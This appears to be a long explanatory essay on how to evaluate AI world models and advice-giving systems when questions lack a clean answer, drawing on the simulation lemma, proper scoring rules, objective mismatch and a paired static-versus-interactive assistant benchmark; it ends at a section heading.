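# How to evaluate AI world models when there is no clean answer

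## World models, benchmarks and questions without a clean answer

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned predictor of how a situation will change, usually in response to a possible action. A robot can use one to predict whether a cup will tip before reaching for the handle. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer relies on something similar, because the quality of the advice depends on the quality of the predictions behind it. Checking a world model requires a ground truth, which is the fact or outcome an evaluator compares an answer with. Many practical questions have no ground truth yet, and some never will.

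*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the "forward models" of motor-control research, which estimate what a motor command will do to the body and its surroundings. It credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term. Usage has since spread so widely that one research community means a compact model for planning and another means a video generator.

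### From one prediction to a rollout

The core of a world model is a conditional probability distribution, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the current state is s and the action is a. The state describes whatever affects what happens next. For a shop, it might include monthly sales, cash in the bank and the number of branches, and the action might be to open a second branch or to wait. The output is a distribution because the same decision in the same circumstances can turn out well or badly. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) adds two distributions to the definition, one for what an observer sees in a given state and one for the reward an action brings, but the step from state to state is the part that definitions generally share.

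A policy is a rule or model that takes a state and returns the next action, whereas a world model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Wang and colleagues also exclude value functions from the definition, because these estimate how good a state is for the agent without describing what will happen in it.

A rollout is a sequence of future states that a world model predicts for a given series of actions. To build one, start from the present state s₀ and the first action a₀, and draw a state s₁ from the model's distribution. Treat s₁ as the new present, apply the next action a₁, draw s₂, and carry on. The probability of a whole sequence of N steps is the product of the single steps:

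P(s₁, …, s_N | s₀, a₀, …, a_{N−1}) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × P(s_N | s_{N−1}, a_{N−1})

Suppose a model gives a new branch a 70% chance of covering its costs in the first year and, if it does, an 80% chance of covering them again in the second. A rollout in which the branch covers its costs in both years has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A planner can draw many rollouts for "open" and many for "wait", then compare the two spreads of outcomes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment and "rollout" for an imagined one. The distinction is useful because much of evaluation consists of comparing the two.

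Only the first step of a rollout starts from a real state. After that, the model works from its own output, so a bad guess about first-year sales carries into the second-year forecast. A model also rarely has access to the full state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may leave nothing informative on the screen. Practical models therefore often condition on the history of observations and actions rather than a single snapshot.

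*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explicitly does not count systems that merely generate believable images or video as world models. A film of a shop's crowded opening day could look convincing but come out the same whatever the owner decided, so it would not help with the decision. The survey *World Models* (2026) likewise lists response to specific actions among the properties that separate a world model from a generic predictor. It adds that a world model is not a perfect simulator and works by leaving things out. An evaluator therefore has to judge which omissions matter. A forecast for the shop can safely omit the colour of the sign, but it should include the rent.

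### Simulators and advisers

Some world models are explicit, meaning a user can give them a state and an action and get back a predicted next state. Video simulators are the most visible kind. In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced one, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, which generates an explorable scene with sound in real time as the user steers. Its page lists limitations that include objects drifting or changing as a simulation continues and a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction.

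Other simulators never produce a picture. A latent-state model compresses each observation into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner chains one-step predictions and scores each plan using the final predicted state and an encoded goal. This can be efficient, but it leaves little for a person to inspect. By contrast, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can read, edit and verify the predictions of text models. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what a computer environment will return after an agent's action. For example, it predicts the resulting out-of-memory error when an agent runs a Python script, and the checkout screen when an agent taps "Buy Now".

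A general language model that gives advice has no such separate predictor to query. Oh calls the world model in such systems implicit, meaning that the predictive regularities are somewhere in the learned representations, but no standalone function models the dynamics. A 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues, cited in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, gives a theoretical reason to expect these regularities, because it shows that an agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model.

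Advice is harder to evaluate than simulation because it combines several judgments. "Open the branch, but insist on a break clause in the lease" depends on forecasts of customer numbers, a guess about how much risk the owner can bear, and a choice between options, but it states only the choice. If the advice turns out badly, any of the three could be at fault. Asking the model to write down its forecasts helps, although they may not be the ones that shaped the advice.

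### What a keyed benchmark takes for granted

Question-answering benchmarks, the usual way to test language models, avoid questions without a clean answer. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and an evaluator scores the model's answers against a key written in advance. The score is normally the fraction of questions where the model's answer matches the key. The method is cheap and repeatable, and it tests every model on the same questions.

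Such a score can be high without measuring what it is meant to measure (construct validity) or predicting anything else (predictive validity). Developers also now report some results that tests of this kind don't cover. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during pre-release testing. An answer key could hardly list every acceptable design, so the natural way to grade one is to build the device and see whether it works.

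Scoring against a key rests on five assumptions, and the shop owner's problem strains every one of them.

1. Someone has already framed the question. The owner may ask about a second branch when the real trouble is that the first one loses money on weekday mornings. A good adviser would notice, and a benchmark has no marks for noticing.
2. A key exists now. No one can write down today whether the branch will be in profit in two years.
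3. Each item can have its own score. A lease sized for twenty staff and a hiring plan for five may each look sensible alone, and together they sink the business.
4. Answering does not change the situation. Advice that people follow does change it: a rival may cut prices when the branch opens, and if every shopkeeper in town consults the same model, several may open on the same street.
5. All errors cost the same. Plain accuracy takes off one mark for a wrong opening date and one mark for missing a likely bankruptcy.

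Test designers can loosen some of these assumptions, for instance by weighting serious errors more heavily, but to drop the assumption that answers change nothing, they need a closed-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs lead to actions that change the environment, and the evaluator scores the result, as in a driving test. In an open-loop test, the evaluator scores predictions or answers without anyone acting on them, as in a written exam on the rules of the road. The Qwen team used both designs. Their benchmark compares the model's predictions with what real computer environments returned, which is open-loop. They also trained agents inside the simulated environments and measured how well those agents then did on separate agent benchmarks, which is closed-loop.

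### An early statement of the problem

Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, described much of this difficulty in a talk at the 2019 EA Global conference. The aim was to get machine learning to help with questions like "Should I get this medical procedure?", but training at the time required either a clear metric or easy feedback on the outputs (Ought, 2019).

Stuhlmüller distinguishes open-ended tasks from tasks where you can tell from the outcome whether the goal has been met. Examples of the latter are winning a game of Go, raising a company's revenue, and persuading someone to buy a book. Their open-ended counterparts are designing a great board game, raising the value a company creates for the world, and finding a book that helps its reader. Most of the work in these open-ended tasks is figuring out what it would mean to do well.

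The talk also gives a practical definition of a hard-to-evaluate question as one where you cannot tell which of two different answers is better. For example, if you ask two experts whether to have laser eye surgery, one might say that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and the other that the operation will pay for itself within ten years. Both answers sound reasonable. The outcomes can take a decade or more to arrive, and they still need interpreting. Checking the reasoning is also hard, because you ask experts about things they understand better than you do.

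Stuhlmüller's proposed solution, "factored evaluation", breaks a big question into smaller ones until each is easy to judge. In Ought's experiments, participants chose between two answers about a Wikipedia article they had not read. One answer came from a person told to be accurate, the other from a person told to trick the judge. Participants could ask sub-questions such as "How strong is that argument?" The talk describes the design but does not establish which questions, if any, it works reliably for.

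Dividing tasks into open and closed is a good start, but it misclassifies at least one case for present purposes. Raising revenue counts as closed because anyone can check the accounts to see whether revenue rose. But someone evaluating an adviser needs to know whether the adviser's plan caused the rise, which the accounts do not show. "Open-ended" covers several different obstacles, and they call for different tests.

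### Four ways to lack a clean answer

"Should I open a second branch?" runs into at least four of them.

In the simplest case, nobody knows the outcome yet. Whether the branch will turn a profit within two years is a question of fact that the accounts will eventually settle. The only obstacle is the wait, but it is a serious one because developers replace their leading models every few months. The model that made the forecast will be long out of use by the time the accounts are in. The result may still be evidence about the method that produced the model, but it comes too late to help anyone choose an adviser today.

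A question can also have many acceptable answers. If the owner asks how to open the branch, a cautious plan built around a six-month pop-up and a bold one built around a long lease might both be good. An evaluator whose answer key lists only one of them would mark the other wrong. Some plans are still bad, such as one that doesn't budget for stock, so the evaluator needs criteria for telling good plans from bad ones.

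Video prediction has the same problem, because the ground truth is a recording of only one of several possible futures. Wang and colleagues warn that common pixel-by-pixel scores can favour a blurred average over a sharp prediction. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, and the score is squared error. The prediction with the best expected score is the average of the two images, which shows a faint ball on each side, a future that cannot occur. A sharp prediction of the ball rolling left shows a possible future but scores badly half the time.

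Waiting does not reveal an outcome that depends on an action nobody took. Suppose the owner opens the branch and total profit rises by a tenth. The town may have been growing anyway, and the original shop alone might have done just as well. What would have happened under the action not taken is a counterfactual, and the shop's accounts cannot show it. Oh reproduces a three-level scheme, based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that shows where the difficulty arises. Association, P(y | x), concerns what tends to go with what, such as how much shops with two branches earn. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns what would follow if this owner opened a second branch. Association can be a very misleading guide to intervention, because thriving shops are the ones that expand. The top level concerns the past, such as whether an owner who opened a branch and lost money would have been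 better off not opening it. A world model used for decisions has to get at least intervention right, but records of what people did are mostly evidence about association.

Finally, the answer depends on the asker's goals. Suppose a model with perfect forecasts gives the branch a 60% chance of adding £40,000 a year and a 40% chance of losing £50,000. The average is a gain of £4,000 (0.6 × 40,000 − 0.4 × 50,000). An owner with large savings who wants to build a chain might reasonably go ahead. An owner who would lose the family home after a £50,000 loss should probably decline, and one who wants free weekends might decline too. P(s′ | s, a) doesn't include the owner's goals, and more data about shops won't reveal them, so an evaluator has to fix the goals in advance or judge how well the adviser found them out.

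### Candidates to replace the key

Researchers can test a world model without an answer key in three main ways. A test of prediction accuracy compares the model's forecasts with what later happens, preferably under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A test of task success measures whether an agent or a person does better by acting on the model's predictions than without them. A counterfactual check compares the predicted difference between the outcomes of two actions with evidence of the real difference, ideally from a randomized experiment.

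Researchers in robotics, where explicit world models are used most heavily, doubt that one measure is enough. Wang and colleagues sort existing tests into predictive fidelity, task performance and the reliability of the model as a simulator, and conclude that none is sufficient alone. A prediction can look right but be physically wrong. A model can also improve a robot's policy because training on prediction gave the robot better internal representations, even though the model's rollouts remain untrustworthy. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, is more willing to rank the measures and treats the real-world performance of an agent trained inside the model as the gold standard, but concedes that it gives little insight into where the model fails. Yang therefore calls for research connecting scores on a model's separate parts with the agent's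 final performance.

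## Theory: when accurate prediction leads to good decisions

Existing mathematical results provide part of the connection that Yang asks for. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have proved how much small prediction errors can distort estimates of a plan's value. Statisticians and weather forecasters have worked out which decision-makers a given accuracy score is useful to. These results link accuracy to good decisions, but more loosely than one might hope.

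### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a shop earns a reward between 0 and 1 each week, with 1 for full takings and 0 for none. A reward t weeks away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later weeks count for less. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99, a policy that brings in full takings every week forever has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the maximum possible.

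Suppose someone estimates a policy's value by running it inside a world model. The model has the correct rewards, but its one-step predictions can be off by up to ε in total variation. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. For example, if the true chance of a good week is 70% and the model predicts 71%, the error is 0.01.

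The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong the estimate can be. Let V(s) be the policy's true value from state s, and V̂(s) its value inside the model. Each equals this week's reward plus the discounted average value of next week's state:

V(s) = r + γ × (average of V over the true next states)

V̂(s) = r + γ × (average of V̂ over the predicted next states)

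Subtracting one line from the other cancels the reward. What remains is error from misplaced probability and error inherited from later weeks. The model puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong states, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so misplaced probability adds at most γε/(1 − γ). If D is the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state, the inherited error is at most γD. Therefore

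D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because one wrong prediction can affect every later week, and the model can make a new wrong prediction each week. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an error of 9.9 out of a possible 100. With ε = 0.01, it allows an error of 99, so it rules out almost nothing.

This is a worst case, and the classic derivation overstates it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion counts another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the model has misplaced all of it. They track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap and obtain the exact worst case, which is about 9.0 and 49.7 for the two examples.

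The valuation error reaches this limit when the real shop has full takings and never closes, but the model gives it a 1% chance each week of closing for good. Every weekly forecast is nearly right, yet the model values the shop at about 50 instead of 100. Ignoring a real 1% chance of closure inflates the value by the same amount. The valuation error gets this large only when the weekly errors all point the same way and lead to an irreversible outcome. A model that overstates sales one week and understates them the next will usually have an error well below the limit.

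A planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, so its loss can be twice the model's error in valuing any one policy. Lobel and Parr show that if the model underrates the best policy by D and overrates the chosen one by D, the planner can lose as much as 2D in reality.

An evaluator who still wants the guarantee will struggle to measure probabilities precisely enough. Estimating a 50% chance with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 250,000 observations of the same decision in the same circumstances. Game simulators can supply that many, but nobody has data on 250,000 comparable second branches.

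### Errors in places nobody tested

The ε in the lemma is the largest error over all states and actions, including those no one has tried. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that needs only the average error over the situations the policy visits inside the model. But test data usually record what some other policy did. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version in which the bound grows with the gap between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated. A model that predicts well for shopkeepers who expanded in good times may be of little use to one considering expansion in bad times.

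Even a model with a perfect record can cause a bad decision. In an example from *Dual-Frontier* (2026), an agent has three options, and its model predicts that all three will fail. The agent compares only the first two, finds no difference, and takes the first, which does fail. However often this happens, only the prediction about the first option is tested, and it is correct every time, although the third option would certainly have succeeded. It is also impossible to tell from logs of the agent's behaviour how much of the loss comes from the model and how much from the agent's narrow search, because that depends on how well the second option would have worked, and the agent never tries it.

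### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The lemma takes the size of the error as given, but evaluators can't measure it directly because they can't observe the true probabilities. They usually use a scoring rule instead, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other probability gives them a worse expected score.

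The Brier score, a popular strictly proper rule, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

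Some reasonable-looking scores reward dishonesty. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% expects a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% but only 0.20 for saying 0%. Ordinary accuracy is better, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classifies it as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

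### A better score and a costlier decision

Honest forecasts are the best ones for every user, but real forecasters make mistakes, so a score also has to rank mistaken forecasts. Suppose a grower can pay 1 to cover the plants for a night, which prevents all frost damage. Frost on uncovered plants costs 10. The expected loss from leaving them uncovered is 10 times the risk of frost, so covering is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. The true risk is 5% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. The grower can follow forecaster X or forecaster Y and takes their numbers at face value.

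| Forecaster | When the true risk is 5% | When the true risk is 20% | Expected Brier score | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | says 12%; grower covers | says 20%; grower covers | 0.106 | 1.00 |
| Y | says 5%; grower does not cover | says 35%; grower covers | 0.115 | 0.75 |

X has the better Brier score because its error of 7 percentage points adds less to the score than Y's error of 15. But X's error crosses the 10% line, so the grower pays for covers on days when the expected loss is only 0.50. Y's larger error doesn't change the grower's decision, because 20% and 35% are both above the line.

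The gap in usefulness between X and Y is as large as it could be. If the grower knew only the average risk of 12.5%, they would cover every night and pay 1.00, so X's forecasts add nothing. Y's forecasts lower the cost to 0.75, as the true probabilities would.

### Whose decisions a score averages over

A 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish explains the reversal. In the version given in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of decision losses over all possible thresholds. Someone with threshold c takes precautions when the forecast is above c. They lose c if the precautions turn out to be unnecessary, and 1 − c if the event happens when they have taken none. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the formula to Shuford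 and colleagues in 1966 and credit Schervish with recognising it as an average over decision problems.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows the calculation. If the forecast is q and the event does not happen, everyone whose threshold c is below q takes an unnecessary precaution. Integrating their loss, 2c, from 0 to q gives q², which is the Brier penalty.

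X's error misleads people with thresholds between 5% and 12%, while Y's misleads people with thresholds between 20% and 35%. The Brier score gives all these people equal weight, and Y misleads more of them. The grower, however, is one of the people X misleads. If a frost cost the grower 4 instead of 10, the threshold would be 25% and X would be the better guide, costing the grower 0.50 a day compared with 0.60 for Y.

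The logarithmic score, the other standard choice, also ranks X ahead of Y. It penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and its weights rise steeply near 0% and 100%. In this example X's errors add 0.014 to the expected score and Y's add 0.027. Plain accuracy is 87.5% for both, because neither ever gives frost a probability above 50%, which amounts to predicting "no frost" every day.

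Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over thresholds that users might plausibly have. Between 5% and 20%, Y does better, because Y makes no serious mistakes in that range. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly adjusts the weights when AI agents forecast their own success, so that a score can penalise overconfidence more heavily. These methods are far from common practice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them and that proper scores were rare.

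All this assumes that people take forecasts at face value. X and Y both distinguish low-risk days from high-risk days perfectly, so a grower with a long record of X's forecasts could correct for its errors. The grower would notice that frost follows only 5% of X's "12%" forecasts, stop covering on those nights, and pay 0.75 a day with either forecaster. This correction requires many past forecasts of the same kind. A shop owner asking once about opening a second branch has none, and so can't correct a miscalibrated forecast.

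The last two columns of the table correspond to a distinction from meteorology. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (it matches what happened) and value (it benefits the people who use it). Proper scoring encourages consistency, the Brier score measures quality, and the grower's costs measure value. Murphy warns that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that better quality on one measure may not bring more value.

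The value of the advice people ask chatbots for is hard to express as a single number. Richardson notes in *Predictability and economic value* that the cost-loss model behind the grower example requires consequences that can be expressed as numbers and a user who cares only about the long-run average. The case of the owner who would lose the family home after one bad year meets neither condition.

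### Training for accuracy, acting for reward

World models used to control robots or game characters raise the same issue over many steps. Developers usually train the model to assign high probability to the transitions in its data, and then a planner uses it to find actions with high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for this situation, in which developers optimise one objective in the hope of improving another.

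They compared likelihood and reward across 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but this relation broke down on data that covered more of the possible states. In a separate experiment, they deliberately altered a good model of the cart. Changing only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood.

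The experiment shows that this failure is possible and that a likelihood score alone could not have ranked the two models correctly. It doesn't show how often the failure happens in practice, because nobody trains models to fail like that. Measuring that requires tests of task success. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the work that followed and describes predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of actions.

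One remedy is to concentrate accuracy where it matters. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near the best known run, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing a very good run in advance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr have shown that the lemma's dependence on horizon and error is structurally tight, so sharper analysis cannot help much, and improvements have to come from changing what the model learns.

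### Wrong in ways that do not matter

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea of accuracy where it matters into a definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a worth to each state. The Bellman update combines them into the expected reward now plus the discounted expected worth of the next state:

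T_π v(s) = average over the policy's actions of [r + γ v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. The models are then interchangeable for planning that uses only those policies and functions, however much they differ otherwise.

Suppose a branch's first year is equally likely to be busy, bringing in £80,000, or quiet, bringing in £20,000. A model that predicts an ordinary year of £50,000 with certainty has the largest possible one-step error, a total variation of 1, because it puts all its probability on something that will not happen. But its expected income is exactly right, so an owner who wants the highest average income loses nothing by using it.

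Now suppose the bank calls in the loan if income falls below £30,000. The true chance of default is 50%, but the model's estimate is zero. Default is a new function to evaluate, and the model is not equivalent for it. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, and that with enough of both, only the true model remains.

They also prove that maximum-likelihood training can miss a model that is equivalent for the task, even when the model class contains one. A model with limited capacity may use it on details that don't affect the plan.

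The principle is attractive for evaluation because it settles which omissions matter, but it does so only for a list of policies and functions chosen beforehand. Relying on it is slightly dangerous because people who ask for advice often find out what they care about partway through the conversation. A general adviser faces so many possible plans and goals that few errors about the business are reliably harmless.

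### From competence back to a world model

Good decisions may also be evidence of accurate prediction. An early version of this claim is the good regulator theorem of 1970, which says that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The theorem is weaker than its reputation, because its definition of a "model" is very loose. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a policy that takes the same action in every state can qualify. The paper's own theorem supports the claim better. It shows that if an agent is competent at a rich enough range of goals, an observer can reconstruct how the environment works from the agent's choices alone.

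The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent has to choose between two goals: the action succeeds at most k times in 100 attempts, or it succeeds more than k times. Its first move commits it to one. A competent agent will choose "more" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90, and it will switch near 70. The switching point gives an estimate of the probability without looking inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for each state, action and next state yields a full estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities P.

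The theorem bounds the error of each estimated probability by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the goal depth, meaning the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, meaning the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.06 at a depth of 101. Lowering it to 0.001 would take a depth of more than 420,000.

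The proof relies on strong assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and the transition probabilities never change. Some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other. The agent is deterministic, and its failure rate holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals. The shop doesn't meet several of these conditions, because towns change, owners see only part of the market, and no sequence of actions reliably leads back from bankruptcy.

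### Why one narrow success is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent can choose optimally every time, yet its choices give no informative bound on any transition probability. A shopkeeper who always reorders flour when the shelf is half empty may be following an excellent rule, but the rule contains no information about what would happen if the price of bread went up.

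Looking further ahead does not help if the agent has only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that an observer who sees the best policy for a single reward function learns n log m bits about an unknown environment with n states and m actions, if all environments are equally likely beforehand. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, whereas describing the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The observer can tell from the policy which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is or why.

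### Replies to the theorem

Some of the assumptions can be dropped. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models recovered from them, yet those models still had low average error. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a proof for this more realistic case, in which an agent does well on average over a set of test goals and may choose actions at random.

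Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, are more critical of the original framing. They prove that, for a broad class of suboptimal agents, no single failure rate holds across all goals once the goals become deep enough. They recommend certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, because an agent can succeed at its tasks even if its model of everything they don't involve is completely wrong. This suits evaluation better, but their basic certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, and an evaluator of open-ended questions lacks that ground truth.

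A deeper objection, from Harwood and colleagues, is that the goals themselves are unnatural. They note that achieving these goals is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities, which makes the conclusion less surprising. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem and illustrates this objection. Even in an environment where every state looks the same, an optimal agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities. The agent can satisfy the test goals by moving mostly at random, and the only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic of the opening bet. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden state, the agent can be optimal without knowing how the underlying world works.

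This objection seems right, and it limits the theorem's use to an evaluator, who must first establish that an agent succeeds at long goals that already test its probabilities. At that point, asking for the probabilities would be easier. The theorem is more useful against the claim that a general agent could do without any knowledge of how its world works. Even there, Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

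Nayebi adds that an agent's perfect choices can reveal what tends to follow from each action, the middle level of Pearl's scheme, but in general cannot reveal what would have happened on the same occasion under a different action. For example, if a leaflet campaign and a discount each fill the shop on half of all days, they might work on the same days or on opposite ones, and the success rates would be the same either way. Nayebi also stresses that success forces an agent to draw only the distinctions that its tasks test. If a model answers every exam question about retail correctly, it must draw the distinctions those questions test, but the theorems don't guarantee anything else that running a shop requires.

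## Does skill at answering questions carry over to acting?

Theory does not settle how often skill at answering questions carries over to acting in practice. To find out, an evaluator can run a paired test, which puts the same model in the same situation twice, once with a question to answer and once with a task to carry out. Any gap between the two scores comes either from the difference between answering and acting or from differences in how the evaluator scored each half.

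### The same scenes as a quiz and as a job

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired test of AI assistants for smart glasses. The team, from Meta and Duke University, built InteractiveBench, a set of 120 household and workplace tasks in a 3D simulator. The assistant sees what a simulated person sees and gives advice in ordinary English, but cannot move anything itself. A second AI model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments) plays the person and turns the advice into actions such as walking, grabbing and opening. When the assistant says the task is done, a program checks every required condition, such as whether the pizza is in the oven and the fridge is shut.

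Each of the six categories has 20 tasks. In one guidance task, the assistant helps a new lab worker put away 14 chemical bottles and clear up broken glass. In one decision task, it works out which of two suppliers is cheaper for an order of 40 filters. The simulated person completes every task with a perfect adviser and none without an adviser, so the score depends on the advice.

For the static version, the team stopped each episode just before the assistant had to answer or decide, and asked one question about the images up to that point. For example, one interactive task is to help someone find and fetch two bottles of coconut milk, and the static question asks only where the bottles are. An automatic judge compares the answer with a reference answer and accepts different wording. Twelve models took the interactive test, and eight of them also took the static one. Anthropic's Claude Fable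 5.1 had the best overall score on both.

| Category | Fable 5.1, static | Fable 5.1, interactive | Average of eight models, static | Average of eight models, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 45% | 20% | 44% | 13% |
| Planning | 65% | 25% | 48% | 19% |
| Accessibility (helping blind users) | 65% | 30% | 53% | 31% |
| Decision | 70% | 85% | 65% | 61% |
| Prevention (warning of mistakes) | 75% | 50% | 68% | 28% |
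| Finding lost objects | 50% | 40% | 47% | 26% |
| All 120 tasks | 62% | 42% | 54% | 30% |

All eight models score lower overall when they have to act than when they answer questions. The average drop is largest for prevention, at 39 percentage points. I think the wording of the questions explains some of that drop.

In the static version of one baking task, the assistant is asked whether to interrupt someone who is about to put dough in the oven, which already hints that something is wrong. In the interactive version, the assistant gets no such question and has to notice for itself that the dough still needs scoring. A keyed benchmark supplies questions that someone has already framed, but in the interactive task, framing the question may be a large part of what the assistant has to do.

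On decisions, the models do almost equally well on average when acting and when answering questions. Fable is the only one of the eight that does better when acting. The difference is three tasks out of 20, which could easily be chance, but it could also plausibly arise because an interactive assistant can gather information. Wang, Wen and colleagues saw models ask the person to look around the room or turn a package over to show its label, whereas the static test supplies a fixed set of images.

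### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The static version asks for one answer, while the interactive version requires every end state to be right. The team also reports partial credit, the average share of objectives completed. With partial credit, Fable's interactive score rises from 41.7% to 54.8%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap with its static score of 61.7%. In accessibility tasks, it rises from 30% to 63%, almost level with the static 65%. A sizeable gap remains for planning (46% interactive against 65% static) and for guidance (32% against 45%).

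Partial credit is not obviously the fairer measure, because a lab worker who puts 13 of 14 bottles in the right cabinet may still have an accident with the last one. But the comparison shows that the gap between 62% and 42% reflects both how much harder it is to act and how much harder it is to get everything right.

Acting also gives a model more chances to fail and to recover. If each instruction had an independent 45% chance of being right, a two-step task would succeed about 20% of the time and a 14-step task almost never. Fable completes 20% of guidance tasks, many of them far longer than two steps, so either its errors cluster in certain tasks or it often corrects them. Success falls as tasks get longer. The team's provisional estimate is a drop of 43 percentage points between the shortest and longest tasks in a category, but longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

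The two versions also use different graders. A program checks the simulator's state in the interactive version, while an automatic judge, which can make errors, interprets free text in the static one. The static scoring is also strict in that it counts an item as a failure if the images do not contain enough evidence to answer it.

With 20 tasks per category, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. Fable's drop in guidance, from 9 of 20 static tasks to 4 of 20 interactive ones, would be weak evidence alone. The pattern is more convincing because all eight models do worse on interactive tasks than on static ones in guidance, planning, prevention and finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best static guidance score of the eight, at 60%, but completes 10% of the interactive guidance tasks.

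Gemini also shows the clearest reversal, answering 62 of the 120 static questions correctly, against 47 for Claude Opus 4.8, but completing only 25 interactive tasks, against 34 for Opus. If their results were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least nine tasks nearly one time in five by chance. This is also the most striking of 28 possible pairs, so it is better evidence that reversals can happen than that Opus 4.8 is the better assistant.

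The simulated person produced results similar to those of real people. Three real people took over the role inside the simulator for 36 of the tasks, with four different assistants. Fable succeeded on 13 tasks with the simulated person and on 15, 16 and 15 with the real ones. For individual tasks, the simulated person's results matched a real person's 84% of the time, and two real people's results matched each other 85% of the time. This is reassuring for this role, but the prompt told the simulated person to follow the assistant's guidance and ask when it was unclear, and many people who seek advice do neither.

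### When real people ask for advice

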